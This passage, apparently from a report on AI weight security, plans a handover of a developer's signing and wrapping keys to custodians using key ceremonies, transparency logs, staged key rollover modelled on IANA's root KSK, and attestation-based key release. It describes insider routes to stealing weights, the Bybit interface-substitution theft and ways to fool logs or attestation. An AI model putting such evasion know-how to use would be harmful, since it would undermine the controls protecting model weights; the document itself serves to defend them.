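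Steps 9 and 10 use different groups of five, so that every card has worked before anyone depends on it. The old wrapping key remains in use until all seven reports from step 14 have arrived. The developer starts re-encrypting its stored weights only after that.

If a single report is missing in step 14, the developer starts again, for the same reason that IANA discards a key after a courier's lapse. The missing report would not expose the key, because one share reveals nothing about it. Starting again on 28 February means holding another ceremony and perhaps postponing the handover, while doing so a month later would mean re-encrypting every stored copy of the weights.

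The script also relies on the module reporting its contents accurately. If someone had tampered with it at the factory, it could report "no keys" and still hold one. IANA compares a new module's serial number and bag number with information that the manufacturer sends separately, and it destroys modules when it retires them. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate for the destruction of two. The developer could destroy its module right after step 10 and use another of the same model later. The price of one device is probably worth paying when the key protects something nobody can revoke.

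### What a small developer could leave out

Ten people and a safe are a lot for a company of 30, but smaller ceremonies exist. ICANN's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts* (2012), written for training, has five staff roles and room for three outside witnesses. CCAT, a telescope project with a data centre at the University of Cologne, has a playbook for creating its own root key with small plug-in security modules and a single witness. The playbook requires the team to stop and reschedule if anything on the checklist is missing, including the witness, and to stop if any file on the supplies drive fails its CCAT hash check.

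Using three custodians with a threshold of two saves the most. If each custodian has a 2% chance of being corrupt, as assumed earlier, this raises the chance of a corrupt quorum from about 1 in 15 million to about 1 in 845. One custodian could also act as the witness, which brings the group down to five people. But the witness at IdenTrust missed a wrong command, and a witness who also has to handle a card will probably miss more.

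The developer could drop the safe controller in steps 2 and 12 and keep the equipment in a locked cupboard. One person could then reach the equipment unobserved, and only the numbered bags would show that this had happened. Leaving out the cameras in step 1 saves little money, and any later dispute would then depend on people's memories.

Step 10 is worth keeping even though step 9 has already shown that the key can be rebuilt, because without it two of the seven custodians' cards would go untested. If both were faulty, the developer would need all five of the other custodians to rebuild the key. If each custodian is available 90% of the time, all five would be available only 59% of the time, compared with 97.4% for at least five of seven. Nobody would discover the problem until the developer needed the key.

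Even the smallest developer should keep the hash check in step 3, the "agreed" before every command, and the reports in step 14. Together they take perhaps half an hour.

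## Witnesses, auditors and public records

Only ten people know first-hand what happened at the hypothetical developer's key ceremony on 22 February. Customers, regulators and most of the developer's staff have to rely on a witness's account, an auditor's opinion or published records that they can check themselves.

A witness sees one session and may miss the crucial command, as happened at IdenTrust. An auditor can examine a whole year, but the company being audited usually pays for the audit. Public records do not depend on anyone's opinion, but someone has to read them, and a company that keeps its own records may be able to change them later.

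### What certificate authorities have to prove

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules through a voluntary body. Under section 6.1.1.1 of the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (version 2.2.8, in force since June 2026), an authority that creates a key for a root certificate must:

- prepare a script and follow it;
- have a qualified auditor watch the whole process, or record all of it on video;
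- obtain a qualified auditor's report on whether it followed its ceremony and on the controls that kept the key intact and secret.

The same duties apply to a key for an intermediate authority that an unrelated company will run. For an authority's own intermediates, the Forum only recommends the script and the auditor or video, and doesn't ask for a report. An authority therefore needs more evidence when somebody else will control the key, as in a transfer.

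An AI developer should have an auditor in the room during the transfer, who can ask to see things like the back of a sealed bag. Cameras are cheap, so the developer should also record a video that another auditor can study years later.

Authorities must also log the creation, backup, recovery and destruction of each key. They must keep these entries for at least two years after they destroy the key or its last certificate expires or is revoked, whichever is later. A root certificate can last about 25 years, so authorities may have to keep some entries for about 27. Model weights have no comparable date, because a copy made during a transfer never expires.

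### What an auditor's opinion covers

On 27 and 28 August 2025, Starfield Technologies, a subsidiary of the domain-name company GoDaddy, created three root keys in Phoenix, Arizona. The accounting firm Schellman reviewed the scripts, tested the controls over keys and passwords during the session, and observed every procedure in person. Three weeks later, in Starfield's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report*, Schellman concluded that management's assertion "is fairly stated, in all material respects".

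Schellman judged only the assertion by Starfield's managers that they had followed the scripts and maintained effective controls. It sought "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. It used a published criterion for key generation from the WebTrust audit programme, so readers can look up what it was testing.

Schellman gives the serial number and SHA-256 fingerprint of each root certificate, which lets anyone confirm that a certificate on their computer is one of the three. It lists the scripts by title but does not reproduce them. It also omits who took part, when each step happened and whether anyone departed from the script, so a reader cannot tell whether the session was interrupted. Two procedures appear twice in the list. Staff may have run them twice, or someone may have made a copying mistake.

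The opinion covers two days, and it would be just as true if somebody had misused the keys a month later.

### IANA's footage and sixteen clean audits

IANA publishes far more about the root KSK. After the November 2026 ceremony, it posted footage from three audit cameras, separately from the live broadcast, and logs from the signing computer and the hardware security module. An outsider can check the time a witness wrote beside a step against the video and both logs. To hide a step, someone would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

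An independent accounting firm also audits the system every year. In January, IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive exception-free audit of the root KSK, for the period ending 30 November 2025. The archive in IANA's *Audit Programs* covers the period since 15 June 2010 without gaps.

In an audit, an "exception" is a control that did not work as described, so this record need not conflict with the many exceptions at IANA's ceremonies. If a smartcard fails and the participants record and handle the failure as the procedure requires, the control has worked.

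Sixteen clean audits are good evidence that IANA does what it promises, but weaker evidence that it promises enough. No new Crypto Officer joined either site from 2017 to 2021, yet the audits stayed clean, presumably because IANA's rule on retiring officers was optional. The auditors also start from the organisation's own account. For ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* on the year to November 2023, Schellman examined ICANN's assertion about its controls.

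### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An organisation that publishes files on its own website can later replace them or show different versions to different visitors. A transparency log makes both actions detectable. It is a list to which the operator can only add entries, and outsiders can check that earlier entries have not changed.

Suppose the hypothetical developer logs four events. A real log computes a SHA-256 hash for each entry. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses two-digit hashes and combines a pair by tripling the left hash, adding the right and keeping the last two digits.

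| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The administrator created a new wrapping key | 14 |
| 2 | One smartcard failed and the administrator replaced it | 52 |
| 3 | The control unit took over | 38 |
| 4 | The developer cancelled the operations group's logins | 67 |

The hashes form a tree. Entries 1 and 2 combine to 3 × 14 + 52 = 94. Entries 3 and 4 combine to 3 × 38 + 67 = 181, which becomes 81. These two results combine to 3 × 94 + 81 = 363, which becomes 63. This is the root hash, and it depends on every entry.

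The developer then signs a checkpoint, a short note with the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. To prove to a customer that entry 3 is in the log, the developer only has to supply the hashes 67 and 94. The customer uses them to compute 81 and then the root hash, 63, without seeing the other entries. With a million entries, the developer would have to supply about 20 hashes.

Other organisations can run log witnesses, which are servers that check each new checkpoint and add a signature of their own, called a cosignature. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, from the open-source specification project C2SP, sets out the procedure. Suppose a log witness last cosigned when there were two entries and the root hash was 94:

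1. The developer sends the old size (2), the new checkpoint (size 4, root hash 63) and a proof that the log only grew. Here, the proof is the single number 81.
2. The log witness checks the developer's signature and confirms that 2 is the size it last cosigned.
3. It computes 3 × 94 + 81 and gets 63, which shows that the first two entries have not changed.
4. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns a cosignature with the time.

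Suppose the developer is embarrassed about the smartcard and changes entry 2 to "no problems", which has a hash of 26. Entries 1 and 2 then combine to 68, and the root hash becomes 85. The log witness still has 94 on file but computes 63 from the proof, so it refuses to cosign. The developer could cheat in this example by sending 3 instead of 81 because the arithmetic is so simple, but nobody knows a practical way to find a number that works with SHA-256.

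The developer could also keep two versions of the log from the start, showing a regulator the one above and the operations group one in which entry 4 extends the group's logins until June. If that entry's hash is 22, the root hash of the second version is 18. A log witness that has cosigned 63 for four entries will not cosign 18 for the same number. Under C2SP's *tlog checkpoint*, a log must never sign two checkpoints that conflict like this, so anyone who obtains both has proof of the deception with the developer's signature on it.

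One log witness is not enough, because the developer could send each version to a different log witness. Readers should accept a checkpoint only if at least q of n log witnesses have cosigned it. Any two accepted checkpoints then share at least 2q − n log witnesses. If readers require two of three, the guaranteed overlap is only one, so a single corrupt log witness could enable the deception. Requiring four of five guarantees an overlap of three, but the log stalls if two log witnesses are offline.

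Under *tlog cosignature*, a cosignature attests that a version of the log was the largest consistent one the log witness had seen at the stated time. Log witnesses do not check whether entries are true, so every one of them will still cosign if the developer writes "logins cancelled" but leaves the logins active. Somebody has to check the entries against what was actually done, and C2SP has not yet settled how to guarantee that these checkers see the same up-to-date log as everyone else.

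### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving ether from a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, to a wallet for daily use. The transfer needed three signatures, and the signers reviewed it on Safe{Wallet}, a web service run by another company. In a statement that day, Bybit (2025) reported that an attack had "masked the signing interface" and that more than $1.5 billion was gone. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

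According to Safe, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers got into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, when the developer downloaded a software project, and then hijacked login sessions to Safe's cloud account. They did not need to break any cryptography. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, the security firm that investigated for Bybit, found altered code from Safe's cloud storage on every machine that had signed, and no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put the clean files back.

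*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the code did. It activated only when it detected one of Bybit's signers. It then saved the genuine transfer, sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signature, and put the genuine details back beside the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The substituted transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet with the attackers' own.

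Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. He said in a livestream that all the signers had seen the correct address on the genuine Safe website, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

The signers had another chance to notice, because their wallets also displayed the request. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faulted them for approving it without verifying the full details on the hardware device. The criticism is fair, but the check would have been difficult. Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and false requests both appear as long strings of code. The most important difference was that the false request had an operation type of 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had approved a legitimate type 1 transaction in January.

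Requiring three signatures helped little because all three signers trusted the same website. Their errors were no more independent than those of custodians who share a device.

Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost about $6.3 billion. As with Bybit, Binance's preliminary investigation found no evidence of leaked wallet keys. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) proposes that independent signers decode the exact data before signing and compare it with an instruction that comes straight from the customer. The prototype rejected all 1,200 invalid requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones, all of them synthetic. When the researchers corrupted the source of the customer's instructions, malicious requests passed, and only a separate spending limit contained the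 damage.

Each approver must therefore check the content on an independent device that decodes the exact data the approver will sign and shows it in readable form. Whoever prepared the request must not be able to alter the device's software. The approver also needs to know from another source what the request should contain, and should refuse to sign if the device cannot decode part of the data.

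Bybit's remedies included having security experts supervise the whole authorisation procedure (Bybit, *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*, 2025). This helps only if the experts can check the transaction without relying on the signers' screens, since in February those screens would have shown them the same false transfer. Bybit (2026) reports that it had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, by August 2026.

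### Checking what a custodian approves

The hypothetical developer's ceremony only partly follows this rule. Two trustees hash the disc on their own laptops, but the witness who says "agreed" reads the same screen as the administrator. The risk grows after the handover, when custodians approve new releases from their desks.

If three custodians have to sign an urgent fix to a safeguard, each custodian's device should fetch the release by a separate route, compute its hash and compare it with the hash awaiting signature. The device should also list the changed settings in plain words, such as "biology filter: on → off", because a bare hash would be as unreadable as the codes on the Bybit signers' devices.

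New weights are harder to check. Nobody can read a terabyte of numbers, and sending the file to the custodians would create copies that the developer is trying to prevent. The custodians can only confirm that the file is the one the safety evaluators tested. Two teams could each hash the file inside the secured rooms, on machines with different administrators, and the evaluators could sign the hash of the version they tested. The custodians' devices would then compare the three hashes.

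### What an AI developer could make public

Outsiders have repeatedly used public records to find problems that insiders had missed or concealed. A reader of IdenTrust's incident report spotted a forbidden field in the certificate, and outsiders discovered WoSign's purchase of StartCom through company registers. WoSign had an auditor at the time, so a private audit would not have been an adequate substitute for public records.

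An AI developer has stronger reasons not to publish than IANA does. Footage shows attackers which equipment to tamper with and whom to bribe or threaten. The code in the Bybit attack contained the addresses of particular wallets and signers, and such information is public on a blockchain. IANA can also tolerate more exposure, because it can revoke its key after a theft.

The developer does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For its registry systems, IANA gives oversight bodies a confidential report and publishes a shorter one. The CA/Browser Forum similarly lets certificate authorities keep their disaster-recovery plans private as long as auditors can see them. The hypothetical developer could divide its records like this:

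| Subject | For the public | For the auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | Date, roles present, each deviation in outline | Full script, footage, serial numbers |
| Custodians | Threshold, outside trustees' names, who appointed them | Their devices and where they keep their shares |
| Weights | A hash of the file combined with a secret random number | The random number and a register of all copies |
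| Old group's access | When it ended | Account names and recovery routes |
| Security flaws | A summary after the repair | Details immediately |

Without the random number, the published hash of the weights would let the buyer of a stolen copy confirm that it was genuine. Log entries need a random number too, because an outsider could otherwise work out a short entry, such as a custodian's name, by hashing every likely candidate.

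Naming the trustees exposes them to pressure, but outsiders need their names to judge whether they are independent. Publishing which devices they use would mainly help attackers.

The developer can keep the log's entries on its own machines and send out only the checkpoints. *Checkpointed Local Log* (Mih, 2026), an early technical proposal, describes such an arrangement. Log witnesses receive only hashes and sizes, so rival AI companies, universities and foreign regulators could all run them. Rivals would be especially suitable because they have little reason to help a competitor hide something. A person who attends the ceremony learns much more and needs vetting, so the outside trustees and an auditor are better candidates to attend.

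The auditor would also need a published standard, as Schellman had. Otherwise the opinion would show only that the developer followed its own rules, which could be lenient.

None of this forces a developer to log a transfer it wants to hide. One remedy is to program the servers to reject a new group's credentials until the servers receive a cosigned checkpoint and proof that the log contains the transfer. A secret transfer would then fail unless somebody also changed the servers' software, so the build administrator from February's inventory must not be able to make that change alone.

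## Switching from the old authority to the new

The hypothetical developer's servers load any release that carries the operations group's signature. The control unit can create its own signing key in an afternoon, but it can't release anything with that key until the servers accept it. The operations group can keep issuing releases until the servers stop accepting its key. If the developer makes these changes in the wrong order, either nobody can release a safety fix or both groups can.

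The usual order for a friendly transfer has seven steps:

1. The old holder signs a message that introduces the new key, so anyone who trusts the old key has a reason to trust the new one.
2. For a while, everyone recognises both keys, but only the old one signs.
3. The organisers measure how many of the systems that rely on the old key also recognise the new one.
4. The new key starts signing and the old key stops.
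5. The organisers watch for failures. They can still go back, because the old key is still trusted.
6. They revoke the old key.
7. They destroy it.

Revocation comes late because it is the first step that the organisers cannot easily undo.

### How resolvers come to accept a new root key

A resolver is a server that looks up internet names for users. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, estimates in *Rolling the root key* (2026) that about 35% of internet users are behind validating resolvers, which also check the signatures on the answers. Each validating resolver stores the public half of the root KSK. If IANA starts signing with a key that a resolver has not stored, the resolver rejects every answer and its users can't reach any website by name.

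Most resolvers can update themselves under an internet standard called RFC 5011. IANA publishes the new key in the root zone, in a set of keys signed with the current one. A resolver that finds the new key there waits 30 days, then adds it to the keys it trusts if it is still there. This wait prevents someone who briefly obtains the old key from installing a successor. Other resolvers get the new key through a software update or from an administrator who types it in.

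IANA doesn't know who runs all these resolvers and cannot order anyone to update one.

### The postponement of 2017

IANA first replaced the root KSK in 2018 and replaced it again in 2026. The dates come from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and, for 2017, from a Verisign researcher's CircleID article (2017).

| Event | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| New key appears in the root zone | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
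| 30-day timer ends | 10 August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| Planned switch | 11 October 2017 | 11 October 2026 |
| Actual switch | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Revocation of the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Removal of the old key | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |

The first switch took place a year late. In 2017 some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted. Most of these added the new key when the timer ended in August, but 6% to 8% still had only the old one in September, so ICANN postponed the switch two weeks before the planned date.

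The researcher called the 6% to 8% a lower bound on possible failures, which now looks too confident. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes the early reports as noisy. Some resolvers reported keys that had never been in the root zone, and others seemed to contradict their own earlier reports, which can happen when several resolvers share an address.

Postponing was still the right decision. There was no sign that anyone had stolen or broken the old key, so using it for another year added little risk, and ICANN and Verisign used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who had not updated. The switch in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends attribute to poor preparation and configuration by the affected organisations.

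### The switch of 11 October 2026

The second time, IANA published the new key 21 months before using it, although the standard requires only 30 days. IANA would like to replace the key every three years and keep each new one on standby for about two years. It has not managed this so far, since each of the first two keys signed for about eight years, and it had to abandon a key it created in 2023. The long standby gives slow operators time to update. It also provides a spare, because most resolvers will already trust the new key if something happens to the current one.

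The switch took place on a Sunday at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had finished as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN had also received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing whether the switch was the cause.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two reported problems with the DNS root zone's change of keys. A mail administrator's servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, so emails were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router complained that its firmware had only the old key. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem on the mailing list where network operators usually discuss outages.

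Tuesday was a little early to call the switch a success, because resolvers may store a copy of the root zone's key list for up to two days. A resolver without the new key can keep working until its copy expires. On Monday, Google's public resolver was still giving out the list with the old signature.

A network operator would not think to check systems like the mail servers or the router. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, pointed to a newer kind of dependent system that gets overlooked, AI-written code that sets up its own name lookups.

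### Two ways of counting who is ready

Before the switch, nobody could say how many people would lose service. There were two measurements, and they gave very different impressions.

Verisign helps run the servers for the root zone, so it sees the reports that resolvers send there. For example, a resolver that trusts both keys may query the name `_ta-4f66-9728`, which contains the identification numbers of the 2017 and 2024 keys in hexadecimal. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had the new key after about 500 days.

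APNIC instead tests from the users' side. It places tests in online advertisements, and a browser that displays one tries to load images from addresses with special names. Under another standard, RFC 8509, a supporting resolver answers one kind of name normally only if it trusts a given key, and otherwise returns an error. It does the reverse for a second kind of name. APNIC first asks about the old key, which every working validating resolver must trust, to find out whether the user's resolver supports the standard. Then it asks about the new key.

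In April 2026, only about 17% of users behind validating resolvers seemed to have one that trusted the new key. That was slightly less than half of the users whose resolvers appeared to support the test. APNIC thought this was improbable, so it added a second question about the new key as a check. The share of users whose resolvers seemed to trust the key then fell to 12%, and another 7% were clearly behind resolvers that did not trust it. The test gave no usable result for the rest.

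Most of the noise arises because a device that gets an error from one resolver tries the next, and if that one doesn't support the test, the name still works. Adding a question also seems to have made more browsers give up before they had loaded everything. APNIC concluded that "we just don't know" whether resolvers in general had picked up the new key.

The 12% excludes users whose resolvers don't support the test, even if those resolvers have the new key, so it is not an estimate of how many people were ready for the switch. APNIC planned to keep measuring through October 2026 but did not expect the results to improve much.

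Verisign's figure of more than 95% doesn't measure how many people were ready either, because it counts a resolver on somebody's laptop the same as one that serves millions of people. Suppose that 95 out of 100 resolvers have the new key and serve 100 people each, while the other five serve 1,900 each. Then 95% of the resolvers are ready, but only half of the people are. The figure also leaves out every resolver that sends no reports, and a poorly maintained resolver is probably less likely to send them.

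Verisign's measurement is the better test of whether the automatic updates work, and it showed fairly convincingly that they do. APNIC asked the more important question, but its method was too noisy to answer it.

### Signatures prepared for a retreat

If the switch had gone badly, IANA would have needed to return to the old key quickly. That requires signatures from the old key, which normally means holding a full ceremony. To avoid the delay, IANA creates signatures for several possible outcomes at each ceremony, so Verisign can change plans by using a different file of signatures.

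The rollover has lettered phases. In ICANN's *2017 KSK Rollover Back Out Plan* (2016), both keys are in the root zone during phase D and the old one signs. In phase E the new one signs. Phases F and G appear to correspond to the revocation and removal of the old key. At the ceremony of 12 November 2026, a month after the switch, IANA produced four sets of signatures for the first quarter of 2027. Their labels suggest these uses:

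| Label in the log | When IANA would use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, E to F | Everything is going well | IANA revokes the old key in January as planned |
| Extend, E to E | Somebody finds a reason to wait | The new key keeps signing and the old one remains trusted |
| Back-out, D to D | IANA has returned to the old key before the end of 2026 | The old key keeps signing in 2027 |
| Back-out, F to G | Revocation itself causes trouble | The revoked key presumably leaves the root zone early |

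The third set is easy to overlook, but without it a reversal in December would last only until that quarter's signatures expired. The fourth is a different kind of fallback, because a resolver that has received the revocation never trusts the old key again, and from then on IANA can only limit the damage and go forward.

These preparations began well before the switch. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), the sets signed in April 2026 allowed for three cases: staying in phase D, returning from D to C (withdrawing the new key from the root zone), and then staying in C.

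Somebody also has to decide when to reverse the change. ICANN's *2018 KSK Rollover Back Out Plan* has the team check its monitoring and open a telephone conference before the change goes live. If a report of trouble meets existing criteria, the team carries out whichever reversal leads to a stable state fastest, and only then plans for the longer term. Setting the criteria in advance is much better than deciding on the spot, as IdenTrust's staff did.

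ICANN's *2017 KSK Rollover Operational Implementation Plan* (2016) calls reversal "a significant step" and also lets the partners extend any phase by one or more quarters instead. ICANN extended a phase in 2017. If somebody notices a problem before the switch, waiting is nearly always safer than going back.

### A plan for the hypothetical developer

The developer has a great advantage over IANA because it knows where its servers are. It can order every machine to store a new key and then check that each one has. Two weeks of overlap should therefore be enough, as long as the February inventory is complete.

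An overlap between the old and new root keys gives nobody new any power, because both belong to IANA. But the developer's old and new keys belong to different groups, so if the servers simply accepted both, either group could release a changed model. The plan below avoids this by limiting what each key may sign. Every server stores a numbered list of accepted keys and their limits, and accepts a new list only if its number is higher than the current list's.

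| Date | Action | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The custodians create a new signing key with a 3-of-7 threshold. The operations group signs list 1, which lets the new key sign one harmless test file and nothing else | Every machine in the inventory has stored list 1 |
| 16–25 February | Each machine loads the test file and restarts | All of them succeed, including standby machines and one restored from a backup |
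| 26 February | The custodians examine the current release and sign it with the new key. Both groups sign lists 2 and 3, and the operations group signs a second test file for later | A spare server accepts lists 2 and 3 in turn |
| 1 March, noon | List 2 goes to all servers. The new key may now sign anything, and the old one counts only for the release of 26 February. Witnesses seal the device with the old key in the safe | One server at each site restarts with the custodians' signature |
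| 1–8 March | Staff watch for failed restarts and rejected files | Seven days pass without an unexplained failure |
| 8 March | The custodians sign list 4, which drops the old key | Every machine refuses the second test file |
| 9 March | Witnesses watch the destruction of the old key | |

List 3 is prepared in advance so that the old key can sign releases again if the new one doesn't work in practice. An outside trustee keeps the file and the sealed device stays in the safe, so the operations group can't reverse the switch by itself. After 8 March the servers have list 4 and will no longer accept list 3.

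The test in late February has each machine use the new key, which is more reliable than having the machine report that it has the key. This test would have caught the problem with the ASUS router. The developer should require every machine to pass, since a single server may handle a tenth of the customers. If a machine fails and nobody can fix it by 1 March, staff should take it out of service. They will be tempted to switch off its signature check instead, but they should not, because anyone who can reach the machine could then load anything onto it.

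A week of monitoring is long enough to catch failures in jobs that run every night or every weekend. Staff should start monthly jobs by hand during that week, because otherwise any failure might not appear until after the developer has destroyed the old key.

If the custodians did not sign the current release, then on 8 March the servers would reject the model they were already running, and any server that restarted would stay down.

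Backups made before 8 March still contain the old list, so a server restored from one would accept the operations group's signature again. Staff have to install list 4 on such a server before connecting it to anything. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the first root key in 2026, seven years after IANA revoked it. Destroying the operations group's old key protects against the cases staff miss, but not against files the group signed earlier.

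The plan covers only the signing key. Agents that are in the middle of customers' tasks at noon need arrangements of their own.

### When a long overlap is wrong

Every step of the plan before noon on 1 March relies on the operations group, which signs the introduction and can release anything until the switch. If the group is hostile, an overlap gives it two more weeks to release a model with a hidden login or to introduce its own key alongside the custodians'.

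The same weakness exists in the root zone. A thief with the old root key could sign a set of keys that included one of his own, and any resolver that received only his version for 30 days would come to trust it. A broken signature algorithm is just as bad, since anyone could then forge the old key's signature on a new key. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* treats a broken algorithm as a compromise of the key. In either case, operators need to get the new key in a way that doesn't rely on the old key's signature. IANA publishes its root keys in a file with a separate signature, and software makers distribute them in their updates.

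When the developer no longer trusts the old holder, it should reverse the usual order by dropping the old key at once and dealing with the broken machines afterwards. Custodians first have to choose a release they believe nobody has tampered with, perhaps one from before the suspicion arose, and sign it with a key the servers already accept. If no such key exists, somebody must install one on every machine by hand, possibly with help from the people under suspicion.

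A standby key solves most of this, and it is the best reason to copy IANA's long overlap. If the servers have recognised the custodians' standby key for months, the slow part of the switch is over before any dispute begins, and the developer can remove a hostile group in minutes. However, somebody could steal the standby key. The custodians should keep its shares apart from those of the working key, and the servers should raise an alarm the first time anyone uses it.

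Cutting the overlap short in a friendly transfer has its own risk, because some machines may not have the new key yet. In September 2017, two months after the new key was published, up to 8% of the reporting resolvers still seemed to have only the old one. A developer that switched on the day the custodians created their key would discover all its forgotten machines at once, while the new team was first using its equipment for real. Some people would probably also want to turn off the signature check until the disruption passed.

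## Handing over access to model weights

After 8 March, the hypothetical developer's servers will reject anything the operations group signs, but anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights could still run it elsewhere. To hand over access to the weights, the developer has to transfer control of the keys to its encrypted copies and find every unencrypted copy.

### Two keys for one file

The wrapping key from the February ceremony encrypts the developer's stored copies directly. That works for backups, which the developer rarely opens, but five custodians can't meet every time a server restarts. The running service needs two other keys. A data key encrypts the weights file, and a second wrapping key, which stays in a hardware security module, encrypts the data key. When a server starts, it sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts and returns it only if the request satisfies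 a release policy. The custodians set this policy but don't review individual requests.

The wrapping key is easy to replace because the module re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the 1-terabyte file. In a transfer, this is not enough, because the data key stays the same and an engineer who saved it beforehand can still open every copy of the file. The control unit should also create a new data key and re-encrypt the file with it, which takes only about 17 minutes per copy at 1 gigabyte per second.

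A weak policy might release the key to any server with a valid login, and the identity administrator from the February inventory could get a login by resetting a password. A better policy also requires attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on current servers. The processor signs a measurement, a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch, and the accelerator supplies its own signed report. Anyone can trace the signatures back to the chip makers.

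### How the Weight Custody Manifest releases a key

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft standard for this kind of release. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a valuable model on their own machines (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). A new control unit is in a similar position if it doesn't yet trust the administrators of the machines it inherits.

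The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and specifies who may unlock them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the manifest lists the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence a server must supply. The model's builder and the organisation that runs the key-release service, known as the broker, both sign it. At the hypothetical developer, the seven custodians could sign for both.

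A release has four steps:

1. The server asks the broker for a challenge, a number that the broker will accept only once.
2. The server creates a temporary key pair. Its hardware signs evidence that covers the challenge, the measurement of the running software and the temporary public key. If the policy requires it, the accelerator adds its own evidence.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the chip makers' certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh. It also looks for the measurement in the manifest.
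4. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Otherwise the server gets nothing.

The challenge prevents an intruder from reusing evidence recorded earlier. The temporary key protects against an intruder who forwards a genuine server's evidence as his own, because only the genuine server can decrypt the reply.

Siddique ran the public example with one manifest and two measurements, one approved and one representing modified serving software. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused the other because the manifest did not list it. The same check would stop the hypothetical developer's build administrator from adding an export function to the serving software and restarting it. It would also block a legitimate security patch missing from the manifest, so the custodians have to approve each update before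 staff install it.

Anyone can write a lenient manifest and sign it with their own valid keys, so the broker's operator has to fix in advance which manifest the broker will accept. Whoever can change that setting can get the weights, and the operations group has to give up the ability to change it at noon on 1 March.

Authorisation under WCM also expires. A server must renew it at a set interval or stop serving and wipe its key. With a six-hour interval, if the broker stops renewing authorisations under the old manifest at noon, any server still using that manifest should stop by 18:00, including one that everybody has forgotten. However, if the broker breaks down for more than six hours, every server in both data centres will stop. A shorter interval removes the old group sooner but leaves less time to repair the broker. Administrators must not be able to set the server's clock, because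 they could then postpone the deadline indefinitely.

### What OPAQUE has tested

WCM is still a developer preview. Pogorelec reports that in the public demonstration, the broker and the server run in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The software passes all 91 checks in its test suite, which confirms that it applies its rules correctly, but the tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. These hardware runs are better evidence, though the company reporting them also promotes the standard.

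By early December 2026, no AI developer seemed to have announced that it was using WCM. Siddique's article, which appeared on the foundation's website on 23 September, doesn't count as independent support, because he is OPAQUE's chief platform officer and OPAQUE (2026) had announced in July that it was joining the foundation.

A finished version would still depend on the hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge evidence that the broker cannot distinguish from genuine evidence. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend toward accepting less resistance to such attacks in return for speed. Encrypting the traffic between processor and accelerator slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. But a developer that rents its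 machines still has to count the cloud provider's staff among the people who might be able to extract the weights.

Attestation also can't show that the approved software is safe. If that software has a function for exporting weights, the function works just as well on an attested server. Siddique acknowledges this, and also that a change of state in a Python program can't show that a production server has erased the key from its memory.

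WCM is a sensible design for the hypothetical developer to study and perhaps test on one spare server, but 1 March would be too early to make the whole service depend on it.

### Copies that a new key cannot reach

Accelerators read the weights on every pass through the model, and *CloakLM* attributes the lack of memory encryption to the prohibitive delay it would add to each read. By the time the control unit replaces a wrapping key, the weights are already sitting in readable form in every working accelerator. Other copies may be out of reach too:

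| Copy | Effect of replacing the wrapping key | What ends the old group's access |
|---|---|---|
| Old encrypted backup | None for anyone who kept the old key or the data key | Re-encrypt with a new data key and destroy the old file |
| Weights in accelerator memory | None | Restart the server with software and administrators the custodians have approved |
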